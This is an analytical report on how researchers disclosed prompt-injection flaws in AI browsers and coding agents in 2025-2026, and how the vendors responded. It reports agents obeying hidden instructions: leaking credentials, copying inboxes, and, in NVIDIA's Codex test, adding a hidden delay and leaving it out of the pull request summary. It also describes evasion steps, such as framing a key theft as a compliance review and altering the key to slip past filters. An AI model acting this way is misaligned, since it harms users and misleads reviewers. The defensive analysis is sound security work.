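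### How Brave built its own agent

Brave released its own agent for testing in December 2025. Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reports that the agent was at first available only in Nightly, the browser's test build. By May 2026 it was available in every version of Brave, but users had to turn it on in the experimental settings.

Brave protects users mainly by isolating the agent in a separate browser profile, which doesn't share cookies, logins or other site data with the user's normal one. With this setup, the Reddit attack on Comet would have failed to get into the user's Gmail inbox, unless the user had also logged in to Gmail in the agent's profile. Isolation works even if the attacker completely fools the model, but it makes the agent less useful, since many tasks people might want to hand over involve their accounts.

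A second model, the alignment checker, compares each proposed action with the user's request. It doesn't receive the web page directly, so hidden text on the page can't give it instructions directly. Brave admits that an attacker who controls the first model could still attack the checker through the first model's output, which the checker reads. The browser also blocks the agent from the browser's settings pages, unencrypted sites and sites that Google's Safe Browsing service has flagged.

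Brave's agent does not fully follow one piece of advice that Brave gave to others. In August 2025 Chaikin and Sahib wrote that sending an email should always require the user's confirmation, whatever the agent had planned. Brave's agent asks for permission only when model-based checks flag an action as risky. Brave explains that people who see too many warnings learn to ignore them. That concern is reasonable, but under this design the decision to warn the user depends on a model that an attacker might fool.

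Brave invited outsiders to test its own agent and offered double its usual bounty for valid security reports about it. The offer was also open to rivals whose products Brave had tested.

### LayerX's rigged game

Two groups published tests of several AI browsers in 2026. Neither repeated Brave's attacks, so the results can't show directly whether the products got safer, but they give some idea of which attacks were still possible.

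The first came from LayerX, a security firm that sells protection for AI browsers and so benefits from showing that they need it. It tested five browsers and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome with an attack called BioShocking, named after a video game whose hero is brainwashed. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page that rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the agent starts to act as if the normal rules don't apply. In the last step, the game directs the agent to copy login details from the user's private code on GitHub and hand them over.

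All six agents leaked the login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* adds that the details were in a harmless test file and that none of the agents flagged the theft as a breach of its rules. LayerX also lists the vendors' responses.

| Product | Vendor | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
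| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | ASI X | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

LayerX gives no success rates and doesn't say how many times it ran the attack, so six out of six shows only that each agent failed at least once. The public heard about BioShocking at the end of June 2026, when The Hacker News covered it in *New BioShocking Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Leaking User Credentials* (2026), but LayerX had reported it to most of the vendors eight months earlier. The result is therefore evidence about the browsers of late 2025, but only weak evidence about those of mid-2026.

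Waiting longer before publishing does not necessarily get a flaw fixed, since the fix depends on the vendor. LayerX waited far longer than Brave did, and by its own account only one of six companies fixed the flaw. There is no recorded response from Fellou to either LayerX or Brave. When Trail of Bits tested agentic browsers, the affected companies declined to take part in coordinated disclosure, and its report *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) does not name the products.

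### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

In the other test, an academic study titled *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven products in January and February 2026. They assumed that some prompt injections will always succeed and asked what an agent could then do.

The researchers built web pages on two domains, each with a different fact about a fictional person, Alice. For example, the main page said that Alice likes cats, while an embedded frame from the other domain said she likes horses. They then asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary that the same-origin policy protects. When an agent didn't do what they asked, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats, and they counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once.

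They also tested whether an agent would type into a page at the user's request, and whether it would follow instructions written on the page. In the second test, which was deliberately crude, the user told the agent to do whatever the page said.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Follows the page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
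| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |

To steal data from a frame, an attacker needs the agent to read the frame, follow the attacker's instructions, and type what it has read into a form that sends it to the attacker. Atlas in Agent Mode did all three, and the researchers made the theft work both from frame to page and from page to frame. In Gemini, Claude and Comet, only the model's refusal to follow the attacker's instructions prevented the theft. Roesner and Kohlbrenner expect someone to find wording that gets past these refusals, as attackers regularly have before.

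Copilot in Edge ignored the frames but freely read the user's other open tabs. Claude for Chrome could read a hidden password and run code inside a page, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner call the most dangerous ability an agent might have. Some agents also mixed up information from different sites in their chat history, so a false fact from one site could appear later in an answer about another.

Comet's result suggests some progress. In July 2025, Comet's assistant obeyed instructions in a Reddit comment that the user had never mentioned. By early 2026, it refused to follow a page's instructions even when the user told it to. But it still read frames from other sites and typed into forms, so anyone who got past the refusal could do a lot of damage. LayerX had got past Comet's defences the previous autumn by presenting a theft as a game.

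Brave's clean row isn't evidence that its new agent is safer than its rivals' agents, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't test that agent. They tested stable releases, and Brave had launched the agent in its Nightly build. The Leo they tested was Brave's ordinary assistant, which couldn't type into a page.

The researchers notified all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft, which helped fund the work, sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington, while Anthropic and Firefox never answered.

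OpenAI's reason reflects a disagreement about what counts as a flaw. OpenAI wanted to see an attack that worked from start to finish, as bug bounties usually require. Roesner and Kohlbrenner think the unsafe access is itself the flaw, because the attack that exploits it can change every week. Vendors that accept only complete attacks will tend to block the particular wording in each report and leave the access as it is. Wang and colleagues have since shown that a browser can restrict that access without a measurable loss of usefulness on their tests.

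### Mozilla's fix for Tabstack

Brave went on testing other companies' products, and in 2026 one of those companies restricted what its agent could do. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes an attack on Tabstack, a Mozilla cloud service that lets AI agents use the web. Brave's researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page. Hidden text on the page made the agent go to a form on another site, enter the conversation so far and submit it.

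Brave reported this on 13 May 2026, and Mozilla confirmed it the next day. On 1 June Mozilla released a fix and Brave verified it. Before publishing, Brave showed Mozilla the relevant part of its write-up, and Mozilla confirmed it was accurate. The post also covered Cotypist, a Mac program that suggests the next words as people type. Text planted in a document could distort its suggestions or make it suggest the user's login details. Cotypist's developers confirmed the problem within a day, but the timeline lists no fix. The danger is smaller because Cotypist can't act on its own and the user has to accept each suggestion.

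Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* names Brave, thanks its researchers and explains the fix in detail, which neither Perplexity nor Opera did. Mozilla assumed that hidden text would sometimes fool the model, so it put a filter between the model's decisions and the browser. The agent may still fill in search boxes and date pickers, but the filter stops it from typing into free-text or sensitive fields and from submitting a form to a different host. These rules depend on the field type and the destination, so they apply however persuasive the hidden text is.

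Mozilla also began to label web content as external before the model reads it. Mozilla calls this protection structural too, but a label helps only if it affects the model's behavior, so the filter is the stronger part of the fix. The filter causes problems for customers who need an agent to fill in forms on other companies' sites, so Mozilla lets them list the sites they trust or switch the protection off altogether.

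## Microsoft's report on Anthropic's Claude Code action

In April 2026, Microsoft reported a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The flaw concerned what the agent could read when it ran inside the automated system that a software project uses to test and publish its code. Anthropic released a fix within a week, and Microsoft published its account a month later. Microsoft sells a competing coding agent, but it has also agreed to invest in Anthropic.

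### An agent inside the build system

Many projects keep their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. On a public project, anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, responds to these events by starting a temporary computer called a runner. The runner carries out steps the project's owners have written, such as testing the proposed change. It often holds secret keys, which some steps need to publish software or use a cloud service.

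Anthropic's Claude Code action starts an agent on the runner. The agent can review a pull request, label an issue or write code, and it may read text written by strangers as it works. The agent also needs an Anthropic API key, a secret that gives the project paid access to Anthropic's models. Anyone who steals the key can use the models at the project's expense.

By default, only people with permission to change a project's code can start the action. RyotaK (2026) points out in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's own example for sorting issues turned this restriction off, and that many projects inherited the setting. Anthropic described the setting as risky in its documentation. Microsoft ran its tests with the restriction off, so its results apply most directly to projects that had also turned it off.

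Microsoft began its research after seeing prompt injection attempts in public projects that used agents from several vendors. Some attackers hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display but the model still receives. In a copy of a major documentation project, an attacker disguised an injection as a feature request, and an AI bot responded by proposing a change that contained malicious code. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the code would have tried to steal login sessions from visitors to the documentation site. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy for practice. It doesn't report any real attack that used the flaw it found in Claude Code.

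### One tool inside the sandbox and one outside

Claude Code's Bash tool runs commands, and its Read tool opens files. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, began reporting flaws in the action to Anthropic in January 2026. In RyotaK's attack, text in an issue made the agent run a command that opened a system file containing the runner's secrets, then copy the secrets into the issue. Linux, the runner's operating system, provides a file of this kind for every running program.

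In March, Anthropic responded by removing its own keys and cloud credentials from any program that Claude Code starts in projects that let the public trigger the action. Anthropic wrote in the release notes that this "removes the read primitive entirely", meaning that an attacker's command would have no key to read. It added that the main Claude Code program kept its keys, which it needs to contact the model.

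The Bash tool could run in a sandbox, a restricted environment without the keys, and Microsoft called this "a solid defense". But Microsoft found that the Read tool ran inside that main program, outside the sandbox, so it could open the program's system file and find the API key there. Anthropic had closed the route RyotaK used, but the key could still be reached through the Read tool.

In Microsoft's demonstration, the kind of text anyone can put in an issue made the agent open the file. Two other defences could still have stopped the theft. Claude is likely to refuse to print something that looks like a key, and GitHub blanks out known types of key in places such as issues and logs. The researchers got past both by disguising the task as a compliance review and having the model alter the key before printing it. The agent could then send the key out through any channel the project allowed,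 such as a comment or a web request. An attacker could check in advance which channels were available, because a public project's settings for the action are also public.

Microsoft owns GitHub's scanner, so the demonstration also exposed a weakness in one of the company's own defences. Microsoft doesn't mention any change to the scanner in its post.

Microsoft doesn't say how many times it ran the attack or how often the model complied. The success rate matters less here than for an attack that has to succeed repeatedly, because a stolen key works until its owner cancels it. The Read tool had access to the file on every attempt, though the model may not have complied each time.

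### What the fix changed

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for vendors. Microsoft says the flaw was fixed on 5 May in Claude Code version 2.1.128, but the changelog from Anthropic (2026) dates that release to 4 May. Microsoft published its account on 5 June, 37 days after the report, so users had a month to update before the details became public.

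Since the fix, the Read tool has blocked access to several files in /proc, the part of Linux that contains information about running programs. Like Mozilla's filter for Tabstack, this block doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The agent still reads strangers' text, though, and may still obey it. Microsoft doesn't say that Anthropic moved the Read tool into the sandbox, where the tool would not have found the key. A list of forbidden files works only if it covers every file that could reveal a secret, and it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from doing other harm.

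Jha's later report, *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, describes how someone with no right to start the agent could wait for a maintainer to start it and then add new text for it to read. The report gives the flaw a CVSS severity score of 7.5. Jha works for CodeAnt AI, which sells code-review software. Anthropic had already tried to prevent a similar attack after RyotaK's reports by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after a run was triggered. Anthropic warns in its documentation that "no system is completely immune to all attacks" and recommends running scripts in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits the damage an attack can do.

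### How Microsoft found the flaw

Microsoft's researchers began with black-box testing, which means studying a product's behaviour without seeing its code. They set up a test project, gained direct control of its runner and had an AI model look for flaws from there. After an hour the model had found nothing useful.

They then gave the model the code for the action and for the software kit it is built on, which Anthropic distributes in a deliberately hard-to-read form. This time people directed the model, analysed what it found and tested variations, which led them to the flaw and a way to exploit it.

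Having the code probably helped a great deal, since the flaw lay in a difference between two tools that is hard to see from outside. But this was not a controlled comparison, because the second attempt had human direction as well as code, and Microsoft doesn't say how long it took or which model it used. The black-box attempt might have succeeded with more time or a better model. A careful reader of Anthropic's March release notes might have suspected the flaw, because Anthropic stated there which program still had the keys.

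Microsoft could get the code without Anthropic's cooperation because the action's code is public and the software kit runs on the customer's own runner. Brave had no such access when it tested Comet. A rival can therefore examine an agent that customers run themselves much more closely than one that stays on the vendor's servers. Attackers have the same access, and an AI model can help them read the code too.

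### CVE, bounty and retest

Users could not have learned about the flaw from Anthropic's notices for the release. In the release notes for version 2.1.128, Anthropic listed more than 30 changes, including a command that picks a random colour for the session, but not the new limits on the Read tool. CISA advises against silent fixes like this, although projects that updated automatically still got the protection.

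Anthropic publishes advisories for some flaws, though it can take a while. Version 2.1.128 also fixed a flaw in a command that saved Claude's replies to a file other users of the same computer could read. This fix is also missing from the release notes, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026), an entry dated 25 June, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 6.1 and includes Anthropic's thanks to the person who reported it.

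Flaws in the GitHub action can get CVE numbers too. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), published on 16 July, describes one that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.74. The record lists GitHub as the authority that assigned the number, so a Microsoft subsidiary was already cataloguing flaws in this product. In its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), Anthropic thanks the reporter and says that projects following the latest version already had the fix.

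Microsoft's post gives no CVE number for the flaw it found and mentions no advisory from Anthropic. Anthropic may have issued one later, since both of the other CVE records came out after the post. If Anthropic decided against it, low severity is an unlikely reason. An attacker needed an account on the victim's computer to exploit the flaw in the saved replies, but any stranger who could write an issue on a project with the risky setting could exploit the flaw Microsoft found.

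The post doesn't mention a bounty either, although Anthropic paid RyotaK $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus for flaws in the same action. It says that Anthropic "mitigated" the issue, but not whether Microsoft retested the product after the fix.

The security company Tenable kept a fuller record of its dealings with Anthropic. According to Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), settings supplied with a pull request could make the action run an attacker's commands. HackerOne's automated triage classed the report as a configuration issue the day after Tenable sent it. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day with a low severity rating, which it later raised to medium. After Anthropic released a fix, Tenable checked it and said it seemed to work.

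The table compares the three reports on the action, all from 2026.

| Reporter | Reported | Fixed | Severity | Bounty | Retest by the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RyotaK | From 12 January | First flaw on 16 January, others by April | CVSS 7.8 | $4,800 | Found further bypasses between February and April |
| Tenable | 12 February | By 24 March | Medium | None mentioned | 25 March |
| Microsoft | 29 April | 5 May | None given | None mentioned | None mentioned |

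Microsoft got the fastest complete fix of the three, but its problem may also have been the simplest to repair. RyotaK's reports took several rounds because new ways around the fixes kept turning up. That is a good reason to record a retest for Microsoft's report too.

### Investor, supplier and competitor

Microsoft had commercial interests in the product it was testing. It owns GitHub, and some GitHub customers were exposed to the flaw. It also sells GitHub Copilot, which competes with Claude Code.

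In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also promised to keep Anthropic's models available in GitHub Copilot, so this competing Microsoft product partly relies on Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other".

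Microsoft was already reducing its use of Claude Code when it published the flaw. Thousands of its developers had been using the tool, but The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft was cancelling most of their licences and moving them to its own tool, GitHub Copilot CLI. The official reason was consolidation, while The Verge's sources pointed to savings before the end of the financial year. Copilot CLI still lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular with the developers. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) covered the cancellations on 22 May, two weeks before Microsoft's post, as an example of the high cost of using AI. None of the reported reasons involved the flaw, which Anthropic had fixed by then.

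The timing could still have helped Microsoft, since a flaw in Claude Code makes the move to Copilot look wiser. But Microsoft was fairly restrained. It waited a month after the fix, gave Anthropic credit for the sandbox and described the wider problem as common to several vendors. However, it demonstrated the problem only on Anthropic's product, even though the earlier "Comment and Control" reports had described a similar attack on GitHub's own agent.

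### The Agents Rule of Two and other advice

Microsoft's main advice to projects is to follow the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent in an automated workflow should never have all three of these capabilities:

- reading untrusted input, such as issues
- reaching sensitive systems or secrets through its tools
- changing things or communicating with the outside through its tools

An agent that labels public issues needs to read strangers' text and make changes, so its tools must not be able to reach any secrets. The Read tool could still reach them after Anthropic's March update, although a project's owners could have believed otherwise. The May fix prevents this, so a project now meets the requirement if no other file or tool gives access to a key.

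How much the rule prevents depends on what counts as sensitive. In the documentation project, the attacker got a bot to propose malicious code without stealing any secret. If the project's code counts as a sensitive system, the bot had all three capabilities and broke the rule, but if only secrets count, it could have followed the rule and still proposed the malicious code.

RyotaK is stricter and recommends against letting the public trigger the action at all, even if the agent's permissions are limited. This caution seems justified, since RyotaK had reported around 50 flaws that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system. Following the advice would mean giving up the automatic sorting of public issues, one of the uses Anthropic had suggested for the setting.

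Microsoft also advises projects to use a separate key for each workflow, give each key as few permissions as possible and watch for unusual use. These measures limit the damage if someone steals a key despite the other defences. Microsoft suggests using the model's standing instructions to tell it to treat text in issues as data, never as commands, but expects this to block only simple attacks.

The earlier recommendations don't require buying anything from Microsoft, and they also apply to other vendors' agents. The last one is more promotional. For a "comprehensive defense", Microsoft refers readers to the design of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, without mentioning that it owns GitHub or presenting any test showing that this design would have stopped the attack. The post ends with a link to Microsoft's security products, much as RyotaK's ends with an advertisement for GMO Flatt Security's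 testing services.

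## NVIDIA's report on OpenAI Codex, and flaws vendors decline to fix

NVIDIA reported a weakness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI considered the report for seven weeks and decided to change nothing, whereas Anthropic released a fix within a week of Microsoft's report. NVIDIA published its findings anyway and called OpenAI's reasoning "a fair assessment". Others whose findings were turned down by vendors in 2025 and 2026 were less accepting.

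### Instructions planted by a software library

A project can include an AGENTS.md file that describes its structure and conventions to coding agents. Codex loads this file before it starts work and treats it as trusted for the whole session (Vaughan, 2026, *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*).

Most projects also rely on dependencies, which are libraries of other people's code. While Codex builds a project, a dependency can run code that writes files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes what a malicious dependency could do with this access. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote a malicious library and a small program that used it and printed a greeting. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting. During the build, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote its own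 AGENTS.md.

The agent followed the instructions in the new file and added a five-minute delay to the program. In a comment, it also asked AI tools not to mention the delay, and the pull request summary left the delay out.

One easy-to-spot sign of the attack was that the greeting hadn't changed in the altered program shown in NVIDIA's report, because the planted file told the agent to ignore the developer's request. A real attacker would probably let the agent do the requested work and add something less obvious than a five-minute wait.

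| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | NVIDIA reports the attack to OpenAI, with a proof of concept |
| 24 July 2025 | OpenAI asks what the attack adds to an ordinary malicious dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the change |
| 28 July 2025 | NVIDIA replies that an AI-assisted attack can adapt, and that manual review has limits |
| 19 August 2025 | OpenAI concludes that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk, and plans no changes |
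| 20 April 2026 | NVIDIA publishes |

NVIDIA doesn't explain why it waited eight months after OpenAI's answer to publish. No fix was coming, so the wait only delayed its advice to developers, such as pinning dependencies to exact versions and watching AGENTS.md for unexpected changes.

OpenAI discussed NVIDIA's report. But it closed another report on Codex as "Not Applicable" on 10 June 2025, the day the report arrived, according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. That report described an attack in which hidden instructions gave an outsider remote control of the machine running Codex.

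### What the agent adds to the attack

OpenAI has a strong case, because anyone who controls a dependency can already run code inside the project. They could put the delay in the library itself, or use the library to steal passwords, without involving an agent. This might also be harder to notice, because a reviewer can see every line the agent changes but may never read the library's code. If the attacker wanted a language model's help, the library could contact one over the internet. If OpenAI stopped Codex from trusting the planted file, the malicious library would still be there.

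But the agent gives the attacker some new abilities, above all influence over what the reviewer reads. Codex can write the summary of a pull request, which a library normally can't, and a reviewer who trusts the summary may only skim the code. OpenAI's argument is strongest if people read every changed line, but NVIDIA doubts that human review can keep up as agents write more software.

The agent can also read each project and adapt the attack to it, whereas a library's author has to write malicious code in advance for projects they may never have seen. Once a developer accepts the agent's change, it stays in the project even if someone later removes the library. NVIDIA ran its test with the agent's internet access turned off. A library might not be able to reach an outside model under that setting, but it could still use Codex.

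Finally, NVIDIA suggests that an attacker could use the pull request to run code in GitHub's automated checks. The computers that run such checks can hold secret keys, as Microsoft's work on Claude Code showed.

NVIDIA describes one demonstration, gives no success rate, and did not measure how much any of this adds. OpenAI's reasoning supports a low severity rating but is less convincing as a reason to do nothing. The planted file wasn't part of the project's saved history, so Codex could have warned the developer that its instructions had changed during the task. NVIDIA's post does not mention any later change by OpenAI.

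OpenAI's argument also doesn't cover attacks that begin with text alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a July 2026 demonstration by Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research group. They hid instructions in the files of an open-source library. When a user asked Codex or Claude Code to review the library, the agent could run malicious code on the user's machine. The attacker had no code running beforehand, and the user may have requested the review to find out whether the library was safe. Backslash Security also warns against running Codex unattended on a project someone else wrote, because Codex trusts instruction files.

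### NVIDIA as supplier, investor and competitor

NVIDIA sells chips to AI companies, including OpenAI. In September 2025, a month after OpenAI turned down the report, the two companies announced that NVIDIA intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. That November, NVIDIA also invested in Anthropic in the same deal as Microsoft, so it has a stake in the maker of Claude Code, which competes with Codex.

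NVIDIA competes with OpenAI more directly through its Nemotron language models. It also makes security software for AI systems, and it recommends two of these tools in its post. One, garak, tests models for weaknesses such as prompt injection, and the other, NeMo Guardrails, filters a model's inputs and outputs. NVIDIA presents no test showing that either would have stopped the attack.

These interests could lead NVIDIA to go easy on a major customer or to exaggerate a danger that its tools address. Its mild verdict on OpenAI's decision could reflect leniency toward a customer, but it could equally reflect honest agreement, since OpenAI's argument is good. NVIDIA also didn't single out OpenAI. In separate work, it found that the coding agent Cursor blocked one attempted attack but installed a malicious package from a pull request.

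### Zenity's reports on Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, was less willing to accept vendors' answers. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, it presented attacks on five AI browsing products. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some vendors issued fixes, while others argued that the behaviour was intended. Zenity had announced a $125 million funding round earlier that week and stood to benefit from the publicity.

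The attack on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome began with an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, Claude ran the attacker's code in the browser. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how the researchers used this to copy the inbox, share the user's Google Drive files with the attacker and take over accounts on other services. The code also ran in the mode that is supposed to make Claude ask before acting.

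Zenity reported the attack on 27 December 2025 and sent a second report, on account takeover, on 12 January 2026. HackerOne closed the second as a duplicate the next day. On 27 January the first report was closed as "Informative", a HackerOne label for useful information that doesn't call for a fix. Anthropic ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme the same day. Zenity gives no further explanation from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Anthropic disputed the danger or just considered prompt injection out of scope.

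While Zenity's reports were open, Anthropic fixed another flaw in the same extension, an ordinary web bug. According to BeyondMachines, the update of 15 January closed a hole that attackers could reach through an outdated component on an Anthropic web address. Even when Anthropic accepts a report, a fix may take a while. TechRadar reports that Anthropic acknowledged two other flaws in the extension a day after Manifold Security sent them in May 2026, but both were still present in the version released on 7 July.

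SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described Zenity's findings on both products as unpatched in August. That month Anthropic added protections that might affect the attack on Claude. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that compares each proposed action with the user's request, much as Brave's alignment checker does, and improved probes that scan web content for hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 under the best safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 16.7% of the time. With the new safeguards, the rate was 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for Claude Opus 5.

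Anthropic doesn't mention Zenity or say whether it tested Zenity's attack, so these figures don't show that the attack no longer works. The same release lets Claude act without the user approving every step, which makes the classifier more important. Anthropic treats prompt injection as a problem worth solving, even though it ruled a report about prompt injection ineligible.

OpenAI gave Zenity a different answer. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes how a comment under a post on X could make OpenAI's Atlas browser send phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another attack, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. A limit in Atlas's code stopped it from pressing the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's AI assistant to place the order, which it did.

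Zenity reported both attacks on 11 January 2026. On 17 February, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" and said it was still working on resistance to prompt injection. Zenity got no patch, even though its report, unlike Roesner and Kohlbrenner's earlier one, included complete attacks.

Zenity says there is no patch because an agentic browser has to read web content and act on it, but that doesn't mean OpenAI could have done nothing. Mozilla limited what Tabstack could submit to other sites, and Zenity never got past the limit on the purchase button. A similar limit on messages would not have stopped the comment from misleading Atlas, but it could have protected the user's contacts. Such limits need careful design, though. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files after a report, and Zenity's researchers then got around the block twice.

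OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August, days after Zenity published. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the browsing features were moving to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Retiring Atlas removed the product Zenity tested but doesn't show whether the same attacks work on its replacements.

### OX Security and the Model Context Protocol

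Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. In one common arrangement, called STDIO, an application starts the tool as a program on the same computer, using a command from its settings. OX Security, which sells software security products, argues in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (2026) that this is a serious design flaw. An attacker who can change the settings can make the application run any command.

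OX says the problem affects Anthropic's official software kits in every supported language. It estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, and says its researchers ran commands on six live platforms. It lists ten affected products with CVE numbers, although two of them share a number. Three of the ten products had patches when OX published.

OX asked Anthropic to fix the problem in the software kits by either allowing only approved commands or running only tools declared in a manifest. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and did not object when OX said it would publish. OX says Anthropic considers the design a secure default and expects developers to check what goes into the settings. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic itself put on the record.

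Other companies gave similar answers, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects.

| Product | Reply to OX | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| FastMCP, a toolkit for MCP | Starting a program this way follows the standard | Not a flaw |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Known issue, with no fix planned soon | Known limitation |
| LangChain, a toolkit for AI applications | The application's author must check untrusted input | User's responsibility |
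| Cursor | By design, and the user must accept the change to the settings | Not a flaw, and partly the user's responsibility |

The best argument for Anthropic's position is that MCP is meant for every kind of tool, so its designers can't predict which programs developers will need to start. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, describes this flexibility as the core of the vendors' case. This part of MCP is meant to start programs on request, and the danger arises when an application lets strangers influence the request.

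OX's best evidence is how many developers made that mistake. Its more than 30 separate disclosures suggest that the current design is easy to misuse, and that a safer default could have protected many products at once. But OX overstates the case in saying that this change would protect everyone instantly. Upsonic, one of the products on its list, already had a list of approved commands, and OX's researchers found a way around it. Developers would also have to install the new kits.

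After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend caution with STDIO, according to Flyingpenguin. This helps developers who read the guidance, but the design stayed the same.

### Who decides what counts as a flaw

A vendor decides whether to change its product and often whether a flaw gets a CVE number, while the reporter decides whether to publish. Neither can make the other agree, but they can ask whether the attack got past a protection the vendor had promised.

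*OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June 2026 feature that switched off live browsing and agent mode to stop prompt injections from stealing data. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers later found a way for crafted content to extract chat data despite these restrictions. OpenAI patched the flaw. The company doesn't expect to eliminate prompt injection, but it had promised that Lockdown Mode would contain the damage.

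By the same standard, Anthropic should have treated at least part of what Zenity reported as a flaw, because the attack worked in a mode that was supposed to ask the user first. The case for calling NVIDIA's finding a flaw is weaker, since Codex was meant to trust AGENTS.md. A drawback of this standard is that vendors write the promises themselves, so a vendor that promises less will have fewer flaws.

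If the vendor says the behaviour is not a flaw, the reporter should first make sure the vendor understood the report, because a rejection can be a mistake, as Opera's was. NVIDIA did this by answering OpenAI's questions. After that, there is little reason to keep the finding secret, since the vendor doesn't plan to fix it. The reporter can give notice and publish, including the vendor's reasons so that readers can judge them. If the vendor is wrong, the attack still works, so the reporter should leave out anything an attacker could copy.

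A known limitation calls for even more care, because both sides agree that users are at risk. The reporter can ask the vendor to limit the damage and set a publication date, as Project Zero does, without waiting for a complete fix. Users need to know which tasks are risky and how to protect themselves, but not how to get past each of the product's filters, which Zenity explained in detail for Atlas. OpenAI was about to discontinue the browser, but it may have kept some of the same filters in its replacements.

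If the vendor says safety is the user's responsibility, the reporter has to reach the people who are supposed to act. OX did this by contacting the makers of individual products and publishing advice for developers. The vendor's answer is reasonable only if those people know about the danger and can do something about it. A developer building on MCP can check which commands an application will run, but someone who asks Claude to summarise their inbox can't check each email for hidden text first.

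## One attack reported to Anthropic, Google and GitHub through bug bounties

By April 2026, Anthropic, Google and GitHub had each paid the security researcher Aonan Guan for reporting essentially the same attack on their coding agents. Guan reported it through the companies' bug bounties, so the case can be compared with the rival audits by Brave, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the attack, but none had issued a security advisory or a CVE number when Guan published it on 15 April.

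### Three agents with the same weakness

Guan first found the attack in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan then found that it also worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on issues, and GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code for issues assigned to it. In an account reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan calls the attack "Comment and Control", a play on "command and control", the usual term for the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked computers. The attacker needs no computer of their own for this channel, because the instructions arrive and the stolen secrets leave as text on GitHub.

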